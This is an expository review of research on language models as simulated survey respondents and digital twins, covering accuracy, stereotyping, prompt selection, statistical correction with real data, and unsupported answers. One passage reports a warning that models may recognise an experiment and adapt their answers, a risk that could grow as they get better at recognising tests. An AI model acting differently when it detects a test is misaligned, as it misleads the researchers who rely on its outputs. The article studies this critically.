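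### What newer models do

The most favourable recent result comes from Hoq and Weninger's *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (April 2026). They started from an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Some saw only the headline, while others also saw an AI system's verdict on it, such as "Unverified". Three models, prompted with short descriptions of the same people, then rated the same headlines, and the researchers ran the same statistical tests on the human and model ratings.

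| | Preference for headlines from one's own side over the other side's (points) | Variation explained by the AI verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.50 | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.18 | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.00 | 16.8% |

Hoq and Weninger conclude that models reproduce the direction of an effect more reliably than its size. Llama 3.2 missed the first effect, so models don't always get even the direction right. But Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 were small and, by 2026, old, and GPT-5.2 came close to people on both measures. The main limitations are that the study was a single experiment and tried only one prompt.

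Results on whole sets of opinions are much worse, even with a newer model. In November 2026, Bang, Kim and Min reported testing three models on American surveys. The table shows the results for one survey, which covered climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes.

| Simulated public compared with people (1 = the same) | Qwen3.8 27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
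| Correlation between views on different issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread of views within each party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variation explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

Most real people form their views issue by issue, and only those who follow politics closely hold consistent views. Nearly all the simulated people took their party's positions. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most extreme, perhaps partly because it answered all of one person's questions in a single reply, at a low reasoning setting, while the other two models answered them separately.

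Researchers often try to restore variety by raising the temperature, adding life stories or telling the model that real people hold mixed views. Bang, Kim and Min found that these methods weakened the correlations between opinions mainly by making the answers more random. If a simulated person's views on climate and taxes are chosen at random, they will be uncorrelated, but the person will also contradict herself when asked again. With Qwen, the test-retest consistency of such personas was 33% to 59% of that of real people who answered twice, ten days apart. A simulated survey repeated after ten days would show about twice as much change of opinion as really occurred among people.

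Their own method gives each persona lasting differences instead. It assigns each one a level of interest in politics, a set of personal values, and issues on which it disagrees with its party. Personas with less interest in politics disagree with their party more often. The method then adjusts the totals to match published survey results for each party. When all methods were equally consistent over time, this one reproduced the correlations between issues best in all six combinations of two open models and three surveys. Its errors were still larger than the differences between two samples of real people, and it helped GPT-6.1 Sol only partly.

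Post-training may be one cause of the stereotyping. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 questions about the economy. The base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them. Centaur's developers also found that post-training makes models worse at predicting people. These findings may help explain why GPT-3, a base model, did well in the first experiments.

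Models can match survey results more closely when they estimate a group's answers than when they play its members. Grief-Albert and colleagues also had models state directly what percentage of a group would choose each option. They measured error as the share of answers that would have to change category to match the survey. Assuming equal shares for every option gives an error of 27%. The post-trained models did worse than that when they played individual respondents, with errors between 37% and 46%. Most of them did better when they estimated the percentages, with errors between 19% and 29%. Claude Opus 4.6, which only made estimates, had an error of 14%.

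A more detailed persona doesn't reliably help. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) tested two open chat models on more than 70,000 answers from the American part of the World Values Survey. Personas did not clearly improve the overall match with the human answers and often made it worse. The largest distortions were in a few questions and in underrepresented groups. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) also reports that personas perform poorly on rare and unusual answers, which matter most in research on minorities.

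### Choosing among prompts without an answer key

When two prompts produce simulated populations with different opinions, a researcher can't look up which is right, as they could with a factual question, because the purpose of simulating a survey is to learn something nobody has measured. The researcher has to choose a prompt, and the result that seems most convincing may simply be the one they expected.

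Surveys of people involve choices too, but repeating one takes time and money, while a simulated survey can be repeated in minutes. If a hypothesis is false and each of 20 reasonable prompts has an independent 5% chance of seeming to confirm it, the chance that at least one will do so is 64%. A researcher can then choose that prompt in good faith, sincerely believing that the one with the sensible result was the best.

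Cummins measured how much the choices made in setting up a simulation affect its results. The first test used 85 people who had completed two questionnaires, one on whether they believe the world is just and one on their gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. Their two scores correlated at 0.26. Cummins simulated these people in 252 ways by varying the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the personal details in the prompt, and whether the model answered the questions together or separately. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78.

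Small changes were enough to alter the conclusion. With GPT-3.5, full personal details and separate questions, only the temperature made the difference between these results:

| Temperature | Simulated correlation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | −0.18 |

Part of the scatter is sampling error, because 85 people are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. When Cummins split them into two halves, the correlations typically differed by 0.24 between the halves, about as much as a typical simulation differed from a human half. The comparison with people is therefore weaker evidence against the simulations than the full range suggests. But the people were the same in every simulation, so human sampling error can't explain why the simulations disagreed so much with one another.

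The second test revisited Argyle and colleagues' study of associations between survey items, using 500 of the original respondents and 66 new configurations. Among the 53 configurations that gave usable results, the match with the human pattern ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so a researcher who tried only one could have called the method either a success or a failure.

Researchers also cannot look up the best settings in earlier work. GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5 with full personal details did best in the second test, but in the first it ranked near the 27th percentile for recovering the correlation. Settings that ranked individuals accurately on the justice questionnaire tended to be slightly worse at recovering the correlation between the two questionnaires.

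Cummins recommends that researchers declare the purpose, the measure of success and the settings they will try before they begin, and report the results for every setting. If human data exist, researchers should choose the settings on one half of the data and check them on the other. In the first test, the best setting matched the first half almost perfectly (0.169 compared with 0.165), but in the second half it gave −0.02 when the true figure was 0.36. In the second test, which had far more people, the match fell only from 0.88 to 0.80.

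Simulating more people doesn't solve these problems. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that going from 500 to 5,000 simulated people reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result, but the logic is sound because more simulated answers reduce random error without reducing the model's bias. A huge sample can therefore give a very precise but wrong estimate. Verasight also found larger errors within parties, where the model pulled every group towards an even split. Bang, Kim and Min found the opposite error, exaggeration, so researchers can't apply a standard correction without knowing how a particular model errs.

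### Correcting simulated answers with real ones

Researchers can measure the bias in simulated survey answers by surveying some real people and simulating the same people. A presentation published by the National Academies describes the resulting estimate as the simulated average plus a correction for bias, and credits the idea to 2023 work on prediction-powered inference and a related method.

Suppose 60% of the people in a simulation of 100,000 support a policy. A pollster interviews 500 people chosen at random from the real population, and 52% support it. Among the simulated versions of these 500, 58% support it, which is 6 points too high. The corrected estimate for the population is therefore 60 − 6 = 54%.

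The correction largely prevents a pollster from getting a preferred result by choosing the prompt. If another prompt gave 75% for the whole population, it would probably also give about 73% for the 500, and the corrected estimate would again be 75 − 21 = 54%. A bad prompt makes the estimate less precise but doesn't push it in a chosen direction, as long as the pollster chooses the prompt before seeing the human answers.

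How much precision the simulation adds depends on how well it predicts who will give which answer. The general version of the estimate gives the simulated answers a weight, w:

estimate = w × (average simulated answer in the population) + average of (real answer − w × simulated answer) among the people surveyed

With w = 1, this is the simple correction above. With w = 0, it ignores the simulation. If the number of simulations is unlimited, the first term has no random error, and all the uncertainty comes from the n people surveyed:

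variance = (σ² − 2wρσs + w²s²) / n

Here σ is the standard deviation of the real answers, s is that of the simulated answers, and ρ is the correlation between them. The variance reaches its minimum, σ²(1 − ρ²)/n, when w = ρσ/s. An ordinary survey of n people has a variance of σ²/n, so a survey of n people combined with the simulation is as precise as an ordinary survey of n/(1 − ρ²) people. With 500 people and a correlation of 0.5, the equivalent sample is 500/0.75, or about 667 people. The margin of error on the policy question would shrink from about 4.4 points to 3.8.

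Without the weighting (w = 1), this gain can disappear. If the real and simulated answers have the same variance σ², the variance of the estimate is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. When the correlation ρ is 0.5, this equals σ²/n, the variance without the simulation. At lower correlations, the simulation makes the estimate less precise.

| Correlation between real and simulated answers | Value of 500 people, best weight | Value of 500 people, no weighting, equal spreads |
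|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 521 | 313 |
| 0.4 | 595 | 417 |
| 0.5 | 667 | 500 |
| 0.7 | 980 | 833 |
| 0.9 | 2,632 | 2,500 |

Too little variety in the simulated answers does less harm here than elsewhere. If their standard deviation is half that of the real answers and the correlation is 0.5, the best weight is 1, which is the weight the simple correction uses, so the simple correction gives the full gain.

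At current correlations, simulated answers are unlikely to greatly reduce the number of real respondents needed for most questions. In Cummins's first test, the best configuration ranked people with a correlation of 0.40 on one questionnaire and 0.22 on the other. If the same correlations held for survey averages, adding simulated answers to a survey of 500 people would make it about as precise as a survey of 595 or 525 people. The 87% agreement on votes in 2016 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.74, which would make the survey about as precise as one of 1,100. But the formula works with any prediction, so a pollster who knows everyone's party could get much of that gain from a simple statistical model. Bang, Kim and Min cite a study in which a purely statistical method matched the best simulated respondents.

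*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) reports that as few as 100 human responses can reduce the bias in estimates to within 5%. It also finds that researchers with a fixed budget should use most of the human responses to correct the simulated estimates rather than to fine-tune the model. But the average answer of 100 randomly chosen people is already unbiased, so the simulation is useful only if it reduces random error. The correction also carries over any bias in the human survey. If people who distrust institutions refuse to take part, the human sample will misrepresent them, and the simulation can't reveal the error.

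### Piloting a study before people take it

Supporters of simulation often want to use it to prepare studies rather than to replace respondents. Cummins cites Anthis and colleagues (2025) as arguing that researchers could use models to repeatedly pilot and improve their studies before any people take part. Argyle and colleagues had already proposed this in 2022, noting that the simulated word lists cost $29. People would still provide the final data, so a mistake in the simulation would not necessarily affect the published result.

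The best evidence for this view comes from tests of whether models can tell which experiments will show an effect. Cummins describes a study by Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4 predicted 476 effects from 70 survey experiments. Its predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85 and did at least as well as human forecasters, but they overstated the size of the effects. Hoq and Weninger cite a replication project in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in dozens of psychological experiments, but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another.

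*UnexpectedParrots* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, October 2026) is a tool that uses simulated participants to test draft studies. Fifty personas take a draft study, and the tool examines their reasoning for signs that they understood a question differently. One draft asked how often people had recently come across content made with AI. A persona who knew little about AI reasoned that it couldn't recognise such content and answered "Not sure", while a persona who knew a lot answered "Often". The question mixed up how much AI content people see with how much they can recognise.

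This use doesn't require the simulated answers to match the public's. An ambiguous question is faulty even if an unrealistic persona exposed the problem, and the researcher can check by rereading it. In another study, on women's access to phones and banking in Ethiopia, the tool flagged questions about borrowing a husband's phone as making no sense for widows and unmarried women.

Hazra and colleagues compared the tool with six human pilot participants and with a chat model that read the draft without simulating anyone. Four of the researchers rated the criticisms from 0 to 3. The tool's criticisms averaged 2.44, the chat model's 2.31 and the human participants' 1.53. The tool's lead over the chat model was not statistically significant, but the tool found 49 serious problems that the chat model missed, and missed 11 that the chat model found.

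The simulation may not fully explain this result, because the chat model was Claude Opus 4.6, while the tool wrote its criticisms using the newer Opus 4.8 and a catalogue of common design errors. A fairer test would give the same model the same catalogue, with and without the simulated reasoning. Twelve experienced researchers who tried the tool on their own studies found it useful, but it needed supervision. They adopted 58% of the suggestions they rated, and lowered the tool's estimate of a problem's severity four times as often as they raised it.

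Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable*, warn that models may recognise an experiment and adapt their answers, whereas researchers usually keep human participants unaware of its exact purpose. Most of their examples come from models of the GPT-4 generation, but this problem could grow as models become better at recognising tests. It matters a great deal if a simulated pilot is meant to predict how people will behave, but very little if the pilot only has to reveal an ambiguous question.

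Using simulations to decide how many people to recruit is hard to defend, since this kind of planning produced the figure of 33 instead of about 300. Using them to choose which hypotheses to test is more reasonable, but some mistakes can go unnoticed. The human experiment will probably correct a simulation that wrongly predicts an effect, but if the simulation wrongly predicts no effect, the researcher may drop the idea and never collect the human data that could reveal the mistake. Using simulations to find faulty questions is the least risky, because the worst outcome is usually a few minutes spent rejecting a bad suggestion.

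## Simulating one particular person

A simulated voter usually represents a kind of person, and errors about individuals can cancel out in a survey total. Some researchers instead want a simulated participant, often called a digital twin, that answers as one real individual would. Errors matter more here because each wrong answer attributes a false opinion to a real person.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tried this with 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours, following a script that began with their life story and went on to work, health, money, politics and policing. On average, it asked 82 follow-up questions and participants spoke about 6,500 words. Participants then completed the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes,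 along with a personality questionnaire, five games for real money and five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

To simulate a person, Park and colleagues gave a chat model that person's transcript and up to four survey questions, and told it to answer exactly as the person would. The original paper used GPT-4o. A revised version from November 2026 repeats the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5.

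### Human inconsistency as a yardstick

Participants gave the same survey answers 79.5% of the time when asked again. If someone says in June that the courts are too lenient and in July that they are about right, no single prediction from that person's transcript can match both answers. In 2024, Park and colleagues therefore divided the model's accuracy for each person by that person's test-retest consistency, which gave the widely quoted figure of 0.85.

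Some survey questions nearly duplicated interview questions, such as whether the participant's mother had worked for pay. The revised paper drops 27 of these, leaving 150 survey questions. On those, GPT-4o matched 65.6% of people's answers, a ratio of 0.83, and Opus 5.5 matched 69.4%, a ratio of 0.88.

The same ratio can come from very different accuracies. A ratio of 0.85 could mean 76.5% accuracy against 90% consistency, or 51% against 60%. The ratio can also exceed 1, so 1 is not a perfect score. Suppose a person answers yes to a question 90% of the time and no the other 10%, at random. Two of their answers agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, but a program that always predicts yes is right 90% of the time, which gives a ratio of 1.10.

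Averaging the ratios can also make a simulation look more accurate than it is. When Opus 5.5 had both the interview and the person's other survey answers, its average ratio on the personality questionnaire was 1.00, which suggests it matched people's own consistency. But the underlying correlations were 0.86 for the model and 0.95 for the people. A few people whose own answers hardly agreed probably raised the average, because their ratios are very large. The main text of the revised paper gives the raw figures instead.

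### What the majority answer scores

The ratio of a model's accuracy to people's consistency with their own answers can be high even when the model has no information about the individuals. Suppose that on every item, 80% of people give the same answer, and people repeat their own answers 90% of the time when asked again. A program that always gives the majority answer is right 80% of the time, so its ratio is 0.80/0.90, or 0.89.

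Real opinions are more divided than that, but the majority answer still does well. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between the majority answer's accuracy and people's own consistency each method closes.

| Method, 150 survey questions | Accuracy | Ratio to people's consistency | Progress beyond the majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.2% | 0.44 | |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
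| Opus 5.5, demographic details only | 60.4% | 0.77 | 5% |
| GPT-4o, interview | 65.6% | 0.83 | 31% |
| Opus 5.5, interview | 69.4% | 0.88 | 50% |
| Opus 5.5, interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 | 100% |

(The ratios for guessing and for the most common answer divide one average by another. The others are averages of individual ratios.)

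Most of GPT-4o's 0.83 can therefore be reached without an interview. Given only demographic details, GPT-4o matched 56.2% of answers, fewer than giving everyone the majority answer did. The newer model and the interviews both improved accuracy. With an interview, Opus 5.5's match rate is halfway between that of the majority answer and the rate at which people match their own answers.

One objection is that the majority answer is an unfair baseline, because someone has to survey people to learn it. A model that guesses the majority view on a new question is useful, but it has estimated a population, and its score is not evidence that it can tell one person from another.

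### Taking the average out

In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (August 2026), Ahn, Mao and Lee subtract the average answer to each question before scoring anything. Suppose people rate hospital spending 80 out of 100 on average and space research 40. One participant rates them 70 and 60, so her deviations are −10 and +20. Her ratings are on average 5 points above other people's, which may just mean that she uses the upper part of the scale. Subtracting those 5 points leaves −15 and +15, which describe what is particular to her views on the two subjects.

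Ahn and colleagues evaluated predictions from four earlier projects with a measure that subtracts each question's average human answer from both the real answers and the predictions, then squares the correlation between what is left. A program that gives everyone the average gets no credit. One of the projects was Peng and colleagues' *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, which used people's answers to an earlier survey of more than 500 questions to predict what they would do in 19 new studies.

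| Source of the predictions | Model | Accuracy, model | Accuracy, average answer | Variation in deviations explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' new studies | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| The earlier survey of the same pool of people | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| Argyle and colleagues' 2016 election survey | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 40 social science experiments | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

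The average answer was more accurate than the model every time, even though the model looks excellent by the old measure. In the second row, people's test-retest accuracy was 81.6%, which gives a ratio of 0.89 for the model and 0.93 for the average answer.

Peng and colleagues had already found the weakness by calculating a correlation across people for each question. Ahn and colleagues report that the average correlation over 164 questions was about 0.2, which corresponds to roughly 4% of the variation.

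People's inconsistency explains only part of this. People in the earlier survey answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation in their deviations persisted. Of that 61%, 6 percentage points came from some people giving higher answers in general, and 55 came from people's stable reactions to particular questions. The model recovered about a tenth of those reactions, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

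Richer personas helped, but GPT-4.1 still explained little of the variation in Peng and colleagues' studies. It explained 0.1% with an empty persona, 2.2% with demographic details and 4.4% with the person's full survey record. A simple statistical model explained 9% by using the same records and learning from other participants' answers to the question. The records evidently contained information that GPT-4.1 didn't use.

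Fine-tuning on human answers made the predictions more varied but less accurate about individuals. The typical spread of predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the variation explained by people's reactions to particular questions fell from 4.3 to 1.7 points. Judging the models by spread alone would therefore have favored the one that was worse at predicting individuals.

### Whether an interview is different

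Ahn and colleagues state in their paper's full title that richer personas "fail to deliver individual fidelity", but they did not test interview transcripts, and most of the models they used are old. Park and colleagues' revised paper includes correlations across people for individual questions, a measure on which knowing the average answer gives no advantage.

| Correlation across people, Opus 5.5 with interview | Model and person | Person two weeks apart |
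|---|---|---|
| Survey questions with ordered answers | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Yes-or-no survey questions | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Personality traits | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Choices within each money game | 0.11 | 0.44 |

The first two rows estimate the correlation between the attitudes behind the answers. This tends to be higher than the correlation between the answers, so these rows aren't directly comparable with Peng and colleagues' 0.2. They are still good evidence that the model can distinguish people by their interviews.

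Park and colleagues also repeated one of Peng and colleagues' tests on 200 participants. Simulations built from demographic details agreed with the real person 61% of the time and with a simulation given no information about the person 75% of the time. Simulations given the interview and survey answers agreed more often with the real person (73%) than with the no-information simulation (64%).

In both papers, a persona helped mainly when it contained something relevant to the question. In the survey that Ahn and colleagues analysed, the model explained 13.4 points of variation on ten questions about support for policies, but only 0.4 on 29 questions about other matters. The interviews covered politics and family at length, and they helped on a survey about those topics but not in the money games. In the games, Opus 5.5's average error was 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as a program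 that predicts the average choice for everyone.

A two-hour interview may also be longer than necessary. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

Other people's answers can partly replace the interview. A conventional machine-learning program reached 69.8% by using a person's survey answers and learning from 200 other participants' answers to the target question. An interview is therefore most useful when nobody has yet asked the question, or when a researcher wants to ask the same simulated people many new questions.

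### Personality and habits

Demographic details are a particularly poor basis for simulating a personality. In *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024) built 1,000 personas from facts about people who had taken a BBC personality test, such as their age, occupation, income and number of children. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then filled in questionnaires as these people.

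A questionnaire measures each trait with several items, and a sociable person should agree with most of the items about sociability. Psychologists measure this consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when answers to related items are strongly correlated, and they usually require at least 0.70. GPT-3.5 reached that level on 3 of 13 scales and GPT-4 on 4. With invented descriptions of four or five sentences, GPT-4 reached it on all 13. A persona that lists an occupation and an income gives little indication of whether the person is sociable or shy, which may be why the answers to related questions were inconsistent. The answers also leaned towards desirable traits, such as agreeableness and conscientiousness.

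Even with newer models, demographic details are not enough to simulate a particular person. In Park and colleagues' data, Opus 5.5 with such details missed people's trait scores by an average of 0.65 points on a scale from 1 to 5, and giving everyone the sample's average score would have produced the same error. The error fell to 0.57 with the interview and to 0.47 with both the interview and survey answers. People's own scores differed by an average of 0.30 points between tests taken two weeks apart.

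Multiple-choice answers also leave out much of how people behave. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) had GPT-4o and 30 people edit article summaries to suit an audience such as children or managers. The researchers wanted to know whether software that learned from each user's edits would write summaries that needed less editing.

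When GPT-4o played the user, both learning methods beat ordinary summaries after a single edit. When people were the users, only one method improved over time, and the eight people who used it mostly just deleted sentences. GPT-4o's edited summaries for children averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people's, and GPT-4o's vocabulary was less varied. A developer who tested the software only on simulated users would have been too optimistic about it.

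The human evidence is also limited, because Gröner and Chiou excluded 34 of the 64 people who finished, either for working too fast or for leaving the first summary unchanged, and some of the rest seemed tired. GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, and it had no real person to imitate. But real users get tired and take shortcuts, and a simulation that leaves this out will give misleading results about software made for them.

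### Opinions the person never gave

A two-hour interview leaves most survey questions unanswered. Park and colleagues had Opus 5.5 read the interview transcripts of 200 participants and label whether the person's answer to each survey question was stated, implied, or neither.

| Share of answers | Stated | Stated or implied | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 questions | 10.5% | 41.4% | 58.6% |
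| Facts and behaviour | 32% | 70% | 30% |
| Political attitudes and votes | 2% | 26% | 74% |
| Social and moral attitudes | 1% | 24% | 76% |

The simulation's instructions still require it to repeat one of the listed options, so for a typical person it gives about 88 of 150 answers without clear support in the transcript. These are mostly opinions, which are usually the reason for simulating someone.

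Even the implied answers vary in strength. One participant said that they rarely missed an election, so the model could reasonably infer that they had voted in 2016. Another described themselves as very liberal, which is labeled as implying a view on the death penalty. Many liberals oppose it, but this participant may not. The simulation presents an inference about liberals in general as one person's opinion.

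Whether such an answer is a hallucination depends on the reference world. If that is the transcript, every unsupported answer is an extrinsic hallucination, even if it happens to be correct. If it is the participant's actual views, only wrong answers are hallucinations. Park and colleagues' accuracy figures use the second standard. Opus 5.5, when given an interview, disagreed with the person's first answer 31% of the time. Some of those disagreements occur because people change their own answers, not because the model was wrong about them.

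On questions where the transcript neither stated nor clearly implied an answer, the interview simulation was still about 5 points more accurate than one built from demographic details, so its unsupported answers weren't random. But a correct guess, a wrong guess and an answer taken directly from the interview all look the same in the output.

Asking again doesn't separate supported answers from unsupported ones either. When Park and colleagues ran the interview simulations a second time for 200 people, 96% of the survey answers stayed the same, compared with 80% when the people themselves answered twice. Even if every changed answer was unsupported, repetition would have exposed only about 7% of the unsupported answers. The simulated people are also too consistent, so a study of how opinions change over two weeks would find almost no change among them.

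### Letting a simulation say how sure it is

One remedy is to have the model give a probability for each option instead of a single answer. Park and colleagues did this for 200 participants and scored the results with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcome (1 for the option the person chose, 0 for the others). Lower scores are better. If the model gives three options 70%, 20% and 10%, the score is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14 when the person chooses the first option and 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.9² = 1.34 when the person chooses the last.

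They also calculated a skill score, which compares the model with a forecast that gives everyone the sample's overall shares. If 60% of the sample chose the first option, that forecast gives every person a 60% chance of choosing it. The model gets a positive score only if it does better than this forecast, so knowing the majority view is not enough. The accuracy figures in the tables above come from the single forced answers.

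Probabilities would let a researcher discard answers below a chosen level of confidence. They would not show where the confidence came from, since a model can assign a high probability to a typical liberal answer without any evidence about the particular liberal being simulated. The labels that Park and colleagues used to study the transcripts would help more. Opus 5.5 had to cite a passage for each answer it labelled stated or implied. A simulation could do the same, and abstain when it found no passage. The abstention would need its own label, such as "not in the interview", because real respondents also say "don't know".

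Under this standard, a simulation would abstain on about three quarters of the questions about political attitudes. It would be a much less attractive substitute for a respondent, but its remaining answers would be easier to check.

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), a position paper whose authors include Michael Bernstein of Park's team, recommends telling the model to predict the person's answers as an expert would, rather than to play the person. This is meant to reduce answers that merely please the user. An answer like "she probably opposes it" is also easier to recognize as an estimate than "I oppose it", which reads as testimony. The paper also argues that most studies have used only a few of the available ways to improve accuracy.

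Park and colleagues make a similar case in the revised paper. Detailed self-reports closed about half the gap between demographic simulations and people on seven of the eight distortions they measured. They suggest adding records of what people actually do, and write that their findings do not establish that simulated observations can or should replace human ones. Four of the authors have a financial interest in Simile, a company that develops such simulations, and three of them founded it after the first analyses but before the revision. Participants consented to the use of their interviews for academic research only.
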